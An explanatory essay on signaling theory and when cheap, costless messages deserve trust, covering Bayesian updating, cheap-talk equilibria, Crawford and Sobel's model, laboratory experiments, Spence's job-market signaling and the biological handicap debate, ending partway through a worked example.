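# When should an agent trust cheap signals? What signaling theory says

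## What is a cheap signal, and what does it mean to trust one?

Signaling theory is the study of how someone who knows something influences someone who doesn't, through acts or features the other can observe. Philosophers, economists and biologists developed it largely independently. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis analyzed communication as a game between a signaler and a receiver. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described a job market in which workers use education to show employers how able they are. Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that animals advertise their quality through features that handicap them, such as the peacock's tail.

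Costly signals later received much of the attention. Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, remarked that someone reading the anthropological reviews might understandably think the theory covered little else. But many messages are cheap, meaning they take almost no effort or resources to send, whether they are true or false. A spoken claim takes only a breath, and a notice at a fork in a path takes only a sheet of paper and a nail, so a liar can produce either as easily as an honest person. People act on such messages all day, though it is not obvious why they should.

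### Senders, receivers, signals and cues

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out a version of the standard model, which has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows some fact about which the receiver has only a prior belief. Economists call this fact the sender's type, even when it isn't a trait of the sender. It can be a worker's ability, or whether a bridge further up the path is still standing. The sender picks a signal, the receiver sees it and picks an action, and the game ends. What each player gets can depend on the type, the signal and the action.

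Sobel's everyday examples are the framed degree in a doctor's office, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a phone message from an old friend. The receiver can infer something from all three, but the senders differ in what they risk and spend. The doctor faces large penalties for misrepresenting her credentials. The manufacturer pays for the endorsement, and the celebrity's reputation may suffer if the product is bad. The friend can leave any message for next to nothing.

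Biologists mostly use John Maynard Smith and David Harper's definition of a signal, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes in its entry on signaling. By this definition, a signal is an act or structure that alters the behavior of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receiver's response has evolved too. For people, learning or deliberate choice can take the place of evolution. A receiver can also learn from a cue, which lacks this history. A wolf that sees a deer limp learns that the deer will be easy prey, but the deer does not limp to inform wolves and gains nothing from their knowing.

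The distinction between cues and signals matters for trust because nobody makes a cue to influence the person who reads it. Fresh footprints on the left-hand track are a cue, and decent evidence that other walkers went left. But if someone makes footprints because they know walkers will follow them, the prints are a signal, and a walker has to consider that person's motives as well as the prints themselves.

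### Three different costs

"Costly" and "cheap" are slippery words here, because a sender can face three separate costs and people often run them together.

One kind of cost comes from sending the signal, and honest and dishonest senders both bear it. Cronk calls these efficacy costs and distinguishes them from strategic costs, which keep a signal honest because an honest sender can bear them more easily than a dishonest one. Efficacy costs can be substantial without making a signal more honest. In Cronk's example, a woman can spend a great deal of time and money on cosmetics, but the spending does not track the health or youth that some women report wanting to convey.

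A signal may also take more effort to send falsely than honestly. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) models people who pose as members of a group they do not belong to, such as a minor with a fake driver's license. In the model, real members show the signs of membership without effort. Impostors have to make an effort, which may mean buying goods, learning skills, changing their appearance or enduring the discomfort of abandoning an identity. Some impostors need more effort than others.

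The penalty is also separate, since a liar suffers it only if caught. House sparrows have status badges, patches of plumage that show how well a bird fights. A bigger badge need not be hard to grow. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) reports that other birds harass, fight or exclude a sparrow whose badge they find misleading, and that biologists think this retaliation stops deceptive badges from spreading.

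A tax return shows how much the three can differ. Filing one costs little, and Fearon observes that falsifying it is practically costless in itself, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from the penalty. By the definition above, a tax return is a cheap signal, but it is still fairly informative. An unsigned notice on an empty path is also cheap, but more worrying, because its author will probably never face a penalty for a false message. Economists model the extreme case as cheap talk, in which messages have no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

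Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved for a broad class of models that honest signaling can be stable whatever its cost to the honest sender, even if that cost is zero or negative. The potential cost of cheating keeps the signals honest. A child who reports a good grade to her parents loses nothing and probably enjoys it, but her parents can still expect the report to be true if a child with a bad grade would be worse off making the same claim.

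### Trust as a change in action

In signaling theory, trusting a signal means acting on it, without the feeling that is part of trust in ordinary speech. The school-grade example comes from *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), in which students in Budapest played a game. The receiver has a resource that both high- and low-quality senders want, but wants to give it only to a high-quality sender. In the paper's usage, the receiver trusts the signal by giving the resource to those who send the high signal and refusing those who do not.

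To trust a message is to act differently because of it. A walker who already meant to go left does not show trust in a "go left" notice by going left. A walker who reads the notice, becomes somewhat more worried and still goes right has updated a belief without trusting the message.

Whether a message deserves trust depends on how good the receiver's choice would have been without it. In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens built a simple model of this and tested it on captive blue jays, which had to choose the correct one of two options. A bird can always ignore the signal and pick the option that is correct most often. In their model, it should follow the signal only when the signal is correct more often than that option. So when one option is nearly always correct, even a fairly accurate signal can be worth ignoring.

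### The notice at the fork

How far should a message move a belief? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) lists as the odds rule is the handiest:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how often the message appears when the claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. In medical testing, these two frequencies are the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. For messages, the second can be called the forgery rate.

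Suppose a traveler reaches a fork and finds a paper notice that reads "Bridge out, take the left track." The bridge on the right-hand track is out 1 day in 50, so the prior odds that it is out are 1 to 49. The notice is up on 80% of the days when the bridge is out and 0.5% of the days when it is fine. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.005 = 160, so the posterior odds are 160 to 49, and the probability that the bridge is out is 77%.

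If false notices appear on 5% of the good days instead, the likelihood ratio drops to 16, the odds to 16 to 49, and the probability to 25%. The drop comes entirely from the change in the forgery rate, since the bridge and the notice's paper and wording are the same.

Counting days shows where the difference comes from. In 10,000 days, the bridge is out on 200, and there is a true notice on 160 of them. The false notices come on the other 9,800 days, when the bridge is open.

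| Forgery rate | Likelihood ratio | True notices | False notices | Chance the bridge is out, given a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 160 | 160 | 49 | 77% |
| 1% | 80 | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 5% | 16 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 20% | 4 | 160 | 1,960 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 160 | 7,840 | 2% |

In the bottom row, the notice is as common on good days as on bad ones, so the traveler's estimate stays at the prior of 2%. The estimate depends mostly on the forgery rate because good days are so numerous. If the path wardens posted a notice on every day the bridge was out, the 77% would rise only to 80%.

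The blue jays' criterion leads to the same conclusion. A traveler who ignores notices and always heads for the bridge chooses wrongly on 200 days in 10,000. One who always obeys them chooses wrongly on 89 days at the lower forgery rate (40 days when the bridge is out and nobody posted a notice, plus 49 days with false notices), but on 530 days at the higher rate. If the two mistakes are equally bad, obeying notices is therefore better than ignoring them at the lower rate and worse at the higher one. But one mistake may well be worse than the other. If heading for a missing bridge in the dark means falling into a river, a 25% chance that the bridge is out is ample reason to turn left.

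### Why the forgery rate moves

So far the problem is statistical, and it would remain so if all false notices were accidental. Some are, such as a notice left up after last month's repair. These leftover notices count toward the forgery rate just as malicious ones do, and their number does not depend on what travelers believe.

But suppose there is an inn on the left-hand track, and its owner gains from false notices only if walkers obey them. If nobody believes notices, she has no reason to put any up, so the false ones dwindle and the notices that remain become worth believing. Once walkers believe them again, she has a reason to put up more false ones. The forgery rate is therefore partly her choice, which she bases on how readily walkers believe notices.

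Fearon's model describes this loop and finds where it settles. The amount of faking depends on how much receivers check, and the amount of checking depends on how much faking there is. He likens it to poker, in which a player should bluff sometimes and an opponent should sometimes call. Let checking cost the receiver *d*, let an undetected fake cost the receiver *l*, and let a fake survive a check with probability *p*. Checking is worth the trouble when the share of fakes among all the signals on display is greater than

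*d* / (*l* × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a walker at the fork can climb a ridge in ten minutes and see the bridge, which shows whether the notice is true, while obeying a false notice wastes an hour. Climbing saves time on average if more than one notice in six is false. At a forgery rate of 0.5%, 49 of 209 notices are false, or nearly one in four, so sensible walkers all climb. The innkeeper's false notices then earn her nothing, and she posts fewer. If she posts almost none, walkers stop climbing and forging becomes profitable again. The two effects balance at 32 false notices to 160 true ones, a forgery rate of about 0.33%.

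The calculation doesn't include the innkeeper's profit. Fearon's most surprising result is that, as long as receivers check some signals but not all, the share of fakes depends only on how much a fake harms receivers and how burdensome a check is for them. If impostors become keener to succeed, receivers check more often and the share of fakes stays the same. The result has limits. If checking is too burdensome or there are few would-be impostors, nobody checks, and everyone who would gain by faking does so. If checks are unreliable and the prize is large, some people keep faking even though receivers check everyone.

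Fearon himself raises a practical weakness. Receivers have to know roughly how many fakes get past them, but a successful fake usually leaves no trace. The traveler who obeys a false notice walks left, never sees the bridge and never learns that the notice was false. Fearon thinks it plausible that receivers therefore overrate their skill at spotting fakes and check too little. Past experience has a deeper flaw as a guide, because the forgery rate depends on how much walkers trust the notices. A careful tally of last year's notices would give the rate at last year's level of trust, and it would be out of date if a good result made walkers more trusting.

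### Equilibrium and its three kinds

Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies, one for the sender and one for the receiver, that neither side gains by changing alone. Sobel's formal statement also requires the receiver to form beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to what senders actually do. The forgery rate the traveler uses in the calculation must be the rate forgers choose when travelers act on the result.

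In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver can infer the type from the signal. Spence's job market can work this way. Suppose a diploma brings 10 in extra wages, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing 6 in wages for an able student and 12 for a weaker one. Only the able student gets the diploma, so employers are right to pay more for it.

In a pooling equilibrium, senders of every type give the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. For example, every job applicant writes "hard-working" on the form, because writing it takes no effort and employers would assume the worst of anyone who left it out. The word doesn't change employers' beliefs about any applicant, so they offer everyone the same wage.

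A hybrid equilibrium lies between these, with types whose signals partly overlap. Customers old enough to buy alcohol show a real ID card, some minors show a fake one, and other minors do not try. A card then makes it more likely, but not certain, that the customer is of age, and the clerk inspects some cards and accepts others without inspection. If fakes are easy to get and inspection always exposes them, then in Fearon's formula the clerk inspects a fraction *v* / (*v* + *c*) of the cards, where *v* is what a minor gains by passing and *c* is what a minor loses by getting caught. With *v* at 1 and *c* at 4, that is one card in five. Every minor would try a fake if the clerk inspected less often, and none would if the clerk inspected more often, so the inspections would then be wasted effort. The notice at the fork is also a hybrid case, with 32 false postings to 160 true ones.

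Real receivers do not always check at the rate the formula predicts. Fearon applied the formula to American tax returns, when the authorities audited roughly one in 130, and found that it would fit only if taxpayers regarded getting caught as about 130 times as bad as successful cheating is good. He guesses that Congress wants few audits because voters dislike them, which would mean that the audit rate reflects politics more than the number of cheats.

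## When is a costless message believable?

In the cheap-talk model, a lie takes no extra effort and brings no penalty, so a receiver can judge a message only by what the sender stands to gain from it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages still affect payoffs through the receiver's response, so they call it a verbal confusion to infer, as some economists do, that the messages are worthless. If the sender's and receiver's interests are close enough, a mistake caused by a misleading message hurts the sender too.

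In their example, Sally applies to the Rayco Corporation, which has a demanding job and an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. The table lists Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second, and it includes two versions of the low-ability case.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability, Sally dislikes the demanding job | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
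| Low ability, Sally likes the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally would dislike the demanding job when her ability is low, she can tell Rayco how able she is and Rayco can believe her, because a lie would put her in a job worth 0 to her. She doesn't need a diploma or any other expensive proof.

Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and Rayco learns nothing from it. Rayco relies on its prior and gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. An able Sally therefore ends up bored, with a payoff of 0. Rayco would have preferred to give her the demanding job had it known her ability, but she can't say anything that a less able Sally wouldn't also say.

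### When every sender wants the same response

The second version of Sally's problem is an example of a general result. Suppose two costless messages lead to different responses, and every type of sender prefers the same response. Then every type sends the message that produces it, so the receiver can't learn the sender's type from any costless message.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models peace overtures formally. An old member of one group meets a young member of another, and each chooses whether to fight or hold back. Some groups are "bad" and always fight. Normal players prefer peace if they are confident enough that the other side will hold back too. A normal player gets 1 from mutual peace, *g* (between 0 and 1) from attacking someone who holds back, and 0 from mutual fighting, and loses *ℓ* by holding back while the other side attacks.

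Before the players act, the old player can send a free message, after which a normal young player holds back with probability *q*. A bad sender expects (1 − *μ*)*gq*, where *μ* is the chance that the young player's group is bad. A normal sender facing a normal opponent gets the larger of *q*(1 + *ℓ*) − *ℓ* from holding back and *gq* from attacking. All of these payoffs rise with *q*, so whether the sender plans to attack or hold back, they choose the message most likely to make the young player hold back. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that free messages are uninformative in every equilibrium of their model, even with any finite number of extra rounds of free talk.

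They also report that very small costs can restore some information if the costs differ by type. Suppose a dovish message costs least for a normal sender whose last encounter was reassuring, a little more for a normal sender whose last encounter was alarming, and at least that much for a bad sender. In their equilibrium, only the reassured sender uses the message, and the young player responds by holding back with a probability proportional to the alarmed sender's cost. For example, suppose peace is worth 1, *g* is 0.5, and the alarmed sender puts the chance of a bad opponent at 20%. If the message would cost that sender 0.004, the probability is 0.004 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 1%. A higher probability would tempt the other types to send the message too.

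The proof has a weakness. When the young player holds back so rarely, even the reassured sender does better by attacking, and a young player who foresaw the attack would never hold back. The finding is therefore probably best treated as suggestive. A related result points to small effects in any case. Kartik (2005) proved in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that when senders can back their words by throwing money away, the set of equilibria changes continuously as the most they can burn shrinks to zero. This means a tiny cost doesn't produce a sudden jump in what people can communicate.

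A costless message can separate types of sender when they want different responses. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found an example in millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A seller in a hurry may prefer that tradeoff, while a patient seller has no reason to imitate it. So buyers can take a round number as a sign that the seller is willing to cut the price, even though any seller could type one.

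### Partly shared interests

Most advisers fall between Sally's two cases. Suppose a warden knows how dangerous a mountain path is today, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A walker asks the warden about the danger, then chooses a level of caution, *a*, on the same scale. The walker's ideal caution equals the danger, *t*. The warden would like somewhat more caution, *t* + *b*, because the warden has to carry out any rescue. Each loses the square of the distance between *a* and their own ideal, so the walker's payoff is −(*t* − *a*)² and the warden's is −(*t* + *b* − *a*)².

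Apart from the mountain setting, this is the standard worked example of the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). The warden can't expect the walker to believe exact figures. If the walker took them at face value, the warden would add *b* to each one. If the walker subtracted *b*, the warden would add 2*b*, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can still be useful here, because a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the walker recognizes only two reports, "fine" and "dangerous", the only exaggeration available may be too large to tempt the warden.

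Let her say "fine" when the danger is below some boundary *x*, and "dangerous" when it is above. A walker who hears "fine" knows only that the danger is between 0 and *x*, and does best to choose the midpoint, *x*/2. After "dangerous", the best choice is (1 + *x*)/2. The warden will keep to this rule only if she is indifferent between the two words when the danger is exactly *x*. Her ideal at that point, *x* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between the walker's two responses:

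*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = 1/4 + *x*/2

which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the walker chooses 0.15 after "fine" and 0.65 after "dangerous". On a day with danger 0.25, the warden would like caution of 0.35. Saying "fine" gets her 0.15, 0.2 too low, while "dangerous" gets her 0.65, 0.3 too high, so she truthfully says "fine".

At a bias of 0.1, the warden cannot use a third word. The halfway condition makes every interval 4*b* longer than the one below it, so three intervals would have lengths *L*, *L* + 4*b* and *L* + 8*b*, or 3*L* + 12*b* in all. The 12*b* alone comes to 1.2, which is more than the whole scale. Three words need a bias below 1/12, and even a bias of 0.01 allows only seven words. With two words, the boundary falls to 0 when *b* reaches 1/4. "Fine" then never applies, and the walker chooses 0.5 whatever the warden says.

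| Bias *b* | Most distinct reports possible | Boundaries | Share of the walker's expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium effectively reports only which interval the truth falls in.

The intervals are unequal, so a statement that goes against the sender's known bias is much more informative than one that agrees with it. At a bias of 0.2, the warden says "fine" only on the safest tenth of days, so a walker who hears it can relax. She says "dangerous" on all other days, so hearing it raises the walker's caution only from 0.5 to 0.55.

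The lost information also hurts the warden. At a bias of 0.1, her average loss is 0.041 with two words, but it would be 0.01 if walkers always learned the exact danger. She would commit to giving accurate figures if she could, but in this model she has no way to do so, and on any given day she would want to exaggerate.

The model also assumes that the walker knows *b*. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) observe in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey with the same title as the 1982 article, that words like "high" and "low" cover different ranges at different biases, so their ordinary meaning only partly determines what a listener should infer. This is a serious problem with unsigned notices, because a reader who doesn't know who wrote one can't tell how far to discount it.

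### Why anyone listens at all

Even when an informative equilibrium exists, the same game has another in which talk is meaningless. If the walker ignores the warden, she may as well pick her words at random, and the walker is then right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game of this kind has one. Even in the version of Sally's story where she has no reason to lie, there is an equilibrium in which Rayco ignores her and always assigns the undemanding job.

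Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd for people who share a language. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A listener may doubt the claim "my ability is high" because of the speaker's motives, but still understands it.

Farrell had turned this idea into a test, which Blume and colleagues explain. When a sender in any equilibrium makes an unexpected claim to belong to some group of types, the receiver should believe it if the types who would gain from being believed are exactly the ones it describes. Babbling fails this test in the aligned version of Sally's story. An able Sally would gain from convincing Rayco that she is able, while a less able Sally would lose, so Rayco should believe the claim instead of ignoring it.

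The test doesn't always favor disclosure. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for that task and she gets 2. If she keeps quiet and Rayco hires her as a manager who will choose the task, she gets 3. In one equilibrium she reveals the answer before she is hired, but this requires Rayco to interpret "I won't tell you" as a disguised statement about one of the tasks. In practice she would surely decline to answer, and Rayco would understand that she was withholding the information.

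Sometimes the test rejects every equilibrium. Blume and colleagues describe a game with two equally likely types, in which a cautious receiver takes a safe action worth 2 to both. The first type would get 3 if the receiver identified it. The second would get only 1 by passing for the first, so the claim "I am the first type" looks credible. But once the first type always makes the claim, anyone who doesn't make it must be the second type. The receiver then takes an action that gives the second type −1, so the second type would rather pass for the first and get 1. Whether a claim is believable thus depends partly on how the receiver treats senders who don't make it.

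### Promises and plans

A message can also concern what the speaker is about to do, and Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such messages. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is *self-committing* if the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to do what the message says.

Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and the town has three equally good restaurants. If Susan tells Roberto "I'm going to Eatery 2", her message passes both tests. If she is going there, she wants him to know, and if she is going elsewhere, she doesn't want to send him to the wrong place. Once she expects him at Eatery 2, she wants to go there too.

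A promise to work hard on a joint project may not be believable. Suppose Susan makes this promise to her partner, Roberto, and they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both worked. Susan wants Roberto to believe that she will work hard even if she won't, and his belief gives her no reason to keep her word.

The economist Robert Aumann raised a harder case. Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag, which takes two hunters, and hunting rabbits. In each pair of payoffs, Artemis's comes first.

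| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because if Artemis expects Calliope to believe it and join her, the stag is worth 9 to her and rabbits only 8. But it isn't self-signaling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to go after the stag, which gives Artemis 8 instead of 7. She would make the statement either way, so Aumann argued that Calliope should learn nothing from it. This matters because Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will too.

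Farrell and Rabin concede that the argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. They point out that when one of two rival firms proposes that both cut output, the proposal isn't self-signaling either, since each firm gains when the other cuts. Yet such conversations are suspect under antitrust law, and they report that experiments generally support that suspicion.

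Their reply is more of a hunch than a proof, but a decent argument supports it. If Artemis is confident that Calliope will believe her, she has no reason to hunt rabbits. The lie makes sense only if she doubts that it will work and tells it just in case. Calliope therefore has to judge whether Artemis expected to be believed, and between people who usually believe each other, she probably did.

### People tell more truth than they should

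Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's model, mostly on undergraduates at UCLA. A computer showed the sender a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely). The sender then gave the receiver a message about it, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, and the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by *d*. Both players knew *d*. No two subjects were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

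Cai and Wang measured honesty by the correlation between the true number and the message, and trust by the correlation between the message and the action. The table compares the prediction of the most informative equilibrium with what they observed.

| Conflict *d* | Number and message: predicted, observed | Message and action: predicted, observed | Number and action: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
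| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

As the theory predicted, honesty and trust both fell as the conflict grew. But except in the nearly aligned case, senders were more truthful than predicted and receivers relied more on their messages. At *d* = 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, so receivers should have chosen 5 every time, but they chose an action from 4 to 6 only about half the time. One session ran for 31 rounds at this level of conflict, and Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning.

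The extra trust lowered receivers' scores. At *d* = 4 they averaged 65.8 points, when always choosing 5 would have earned them about 71.6. Senders averaged 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. The messages did contain information, but receivers trusted them too much. When the message was "5", for example, the true number averaged 3.25, so a receiver who took the message at face value aimed too high.

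Senders sometimes tell the truth when theory predicts that it won't pay, possibly because they prefer honesty or because their strategic thinking is limited. Cai and Wang could classify about 75% of their subjects by how many steps ahead they seemed to reason. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed the message. Other senders named the action they wanted, and other receivers subtracted *d* from the message. In *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. They found that the vast majority of strategic truth-telling was a best response to the sender's beliefs, which suggests that most of these senders weren't sacrificing money for honesty.

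The difficulty of the game may also matter. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) again found more truth-telling than equilibrium predicts when subjects in Taiwan played a game with five possible numbers, but behavior came closer to equilibrium when there were only three. People do seem to share less information as their preferences diverge. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) review 25 years of experiments and report support for this prediction, but little or none for the exact equilibrium.

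Cheap talk also affects language models, though it isn't clear that they believe it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, in 19,200 pairs. In half the pairs, each player sent the other a one-sentence message before each round. Players switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They also cooperated and earned more with messages. But the experiment mainly measured how steadily models repeated their actions, and it didn't test whether the messages were true. Messages reduced switching slightly more in the prisoner's dilemma (46 percentage points) than in the stag hunt (39), although a promise to cooperate is less credible in the prisoner's dilemma, at least in a single round. In a follow-up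 on one of the models, Falcon, unrelated filler text steadied its choices about as much as a real message did.

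## Does a signal have to be costly to be honest?

An able Sally couldn't get the demanding job by saying she was able, because a less able Sally would have said the same. But she might get it by doing something that a less able Sally would find too costly to copy. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how a diploma can work this way, even if the course doesn't make anyone better at the job.

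In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers believe that anyone with at least *k* units is one of the more productive workers, so they pay those people 2 and everyone else 1. A less productive worker would end up with 2 − *k* by getting the education and 1 by skipping it, so they skip it if *k* is more than 1. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − *k*/2 by getting it, which is better than 1 if *k* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employers' belief is correct.

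The amount the productive workers pay is fairly arbitrary. If *k* is 1.1, they pay 0.55 each, and if *k* is 1.9, they pay 0.95, but employers learn the same thing from the diploma. The signal can even leave everyone who sends it worse off. If half the workers were of each kind and nobody could get a diploma, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With diplomas, the productive workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, and the others get 1.

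A costly signal can be honest, but the claim that an honest signal has to be costly is much stronger. That claim came from biology.

### Zahavi's handicap and Grafen's model

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace the idea to a problem Darwin left open. Darwin thought showy plumage could spread despite harming survival, as long as it won a male enough mates. But he didn't explain why females should prefer showy males. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that females prefer them because of the harm, since a handicap tests a mate's quality. On this view, a peahen can treat a peacock's train as a survival test he has passed.

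Zahavi later argued that signals are wasteful as well as costly, that the waste makes them reliable, and that they evolve under a special "signal selection" that favors waste, whereas ordinary natural selection favors efficiency. He called this the handicap principle and applied it to all signals. Penn and Számadó object that it lacks a mechanism by which the cost would stop a poor-quality male from growing the same tail. They are more receptive to Zahavi's separate 1977 proposal that males adjust their displays to their own condition and to how much risk they can bear.

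Biologists argued about handicaps until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to settle the matter. In its simplest form, a male of quality *q*, a number between 0 and 1, chooses how strongly to advertise, *a*. His chance of surviving is *q* to the power *a*. His mating success depends on the female's response, *p*, and a constant, *r*. His fitness is the product of the two:

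*w* = *p*ʳ × *q*ᵃ

A male of quality 0.7 has a 70% chance of surviving at advertising level 1 and a 49% chance at level 2. For a male of quality 0.5, the chances are 50% and 25%. Moving to level 2 therefore leaves the better male with seven-tenths of his original chance and the lower-quality male with half. The better male gains from the stronger display only if it raises his mating success by more than 43%, while the other gains only if it more than doubles his. If it raises mating success by 60%, only the better male gains, so a female who sees the stronger display can infer that he is the better one.

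Grafen concluded that Zahavi was right and that any character signaling quality "must be a handicap". Most biologists accepted this. The handicap principle went into textbooks, and researchers used it to explain human generosity, religious rituals and monumental architecture.

But the arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. The poorer male refrains from copying the display because he himself would lose half his chance of survival. The better male also loses some of his chance of survival, but his loss doesn't deter anyone from lying. Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread his own model, which they think supports Zahavi's second idea rather than the handicap principle. The model also involves no waste, because each male picks the display that gives him the highest fitness.

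### The extra cost of a lie

The condition for honesty is easiest to see with only two signals, a high one and a low one. Let *V* be what a sender gains when the receiver believes the high signal, and let *c* be the extra cost of sending the high signal instead of the low one. High-quality senders will send the high signal, and low-quality senders won't, if

*c* (honest sender) < *V* < *c* (liar).

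In the diploma example with 10 in extra wages, these numbers were 6, 10 and 12. Now suppose the able student enjoys the course so much that she would pay 2 to attend it. Her extra cost is −2, the inequality still holds, and employers learn as much from the diploma as before. If the course became harder for everyone, with costs of 11 and 17, nobody would take it, and if it became easier, with costs of 4 and 9, everyone would. So the honest sender's cost can be too high for the signal to work, but not too low.

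The inequality contains only *extra* costs, so it puts no limit on what an honest sender pays in total. If the college charged every young person in town a fee of 3, whether or not they enrolled, able students would be poorer but their choice would be the same. (A fee that people could escape by leaving town might change who is there to choose.)

A costly signal can also be false. Some birds lure predators away by pretending to have a broken wing. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) points out that this deception persists because its benefits outweigh the danger to the bird.

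Differences in benefit can keep signals honest, just as differences in cost can. In a model that H. C. J. Godfray published in 1991, nestlings beg their parents for food. If calling attracts predators and is equally dangerous for hungry and full chicks, begging can be worth the risk for a hungry chick but not for a full one, because the hungry chick gains more from a meal. When a signal is equally costly for every sender, any cost that deters liars also falls on honest senders.

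The same signal can cost an honest sender more than it would cost a liar. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues give a numerical example that could describe two chicks, one full and one so weak with hunger that begging exhausts it. The full chick does best with a signal strength of about 2.6 and the hungry chick with about 5.7. Moving from the weaker signal to the stronger one would cost the hungry chick an extra 1.82 but bring it 1.95 more in benefits, so it begs harder. The same move would cost the full chick only 1.01 but bring it only 0.68. Comparing costs alone would wrongly suggest that the full chick has more reason to beg hard.

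Several biologists, including Számadó in an earlier paper, had suggested versions of the rule that honest senders get more benefit per unit of cost. The example fits that rule poorly, because the hungry chick gets less benefit per unit of cost than the full chick. At its own best signal, the hungry chick has a cost of 5.7 and a benefit of 6.4, while the full chick has a cost of 0.9 and a benefit of 3.3. Honesty still needs a differential trade-off, meaning that when each sender's extra benefit is weighed against its own extra cost, signaling is less worthwhile for a liar than for an honest sender.

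### Honest signals that cost almost nothing

Biologists already knew that honest signals could be cheap in models with two signals. But many real signals vary continuously, and Grafen's and Godfray's models of these seemed to require a substantial cost for honesty. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom's *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001) showed that continuous signals can also be honest without a substantial cost.

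They began with a toy model in which a sender can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every sender then signals its true quality and bears no cost. Probably nothing in nature works quite like this, so they also showed that the cost can rise smoothly, as long as the rise is steep and comes in the right place.

For example, suppose a sender always gains 1 from being taken for one unit better. The signal is free until it comes within 0.01 of the sender's true quality. From there, the marginal cost of a stronger signal rises steadily, reaching 1 per unit at the true quality and continuing to rise beyond it. The sender will strengthen the signal as long as doing so gains more than it costs, so it will stop at its true quality. A sender of quality 5 therefore gets a reputation worth 5 at a total cost of 0.005, the area of a triangle (½ × 0.01 ×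 1).

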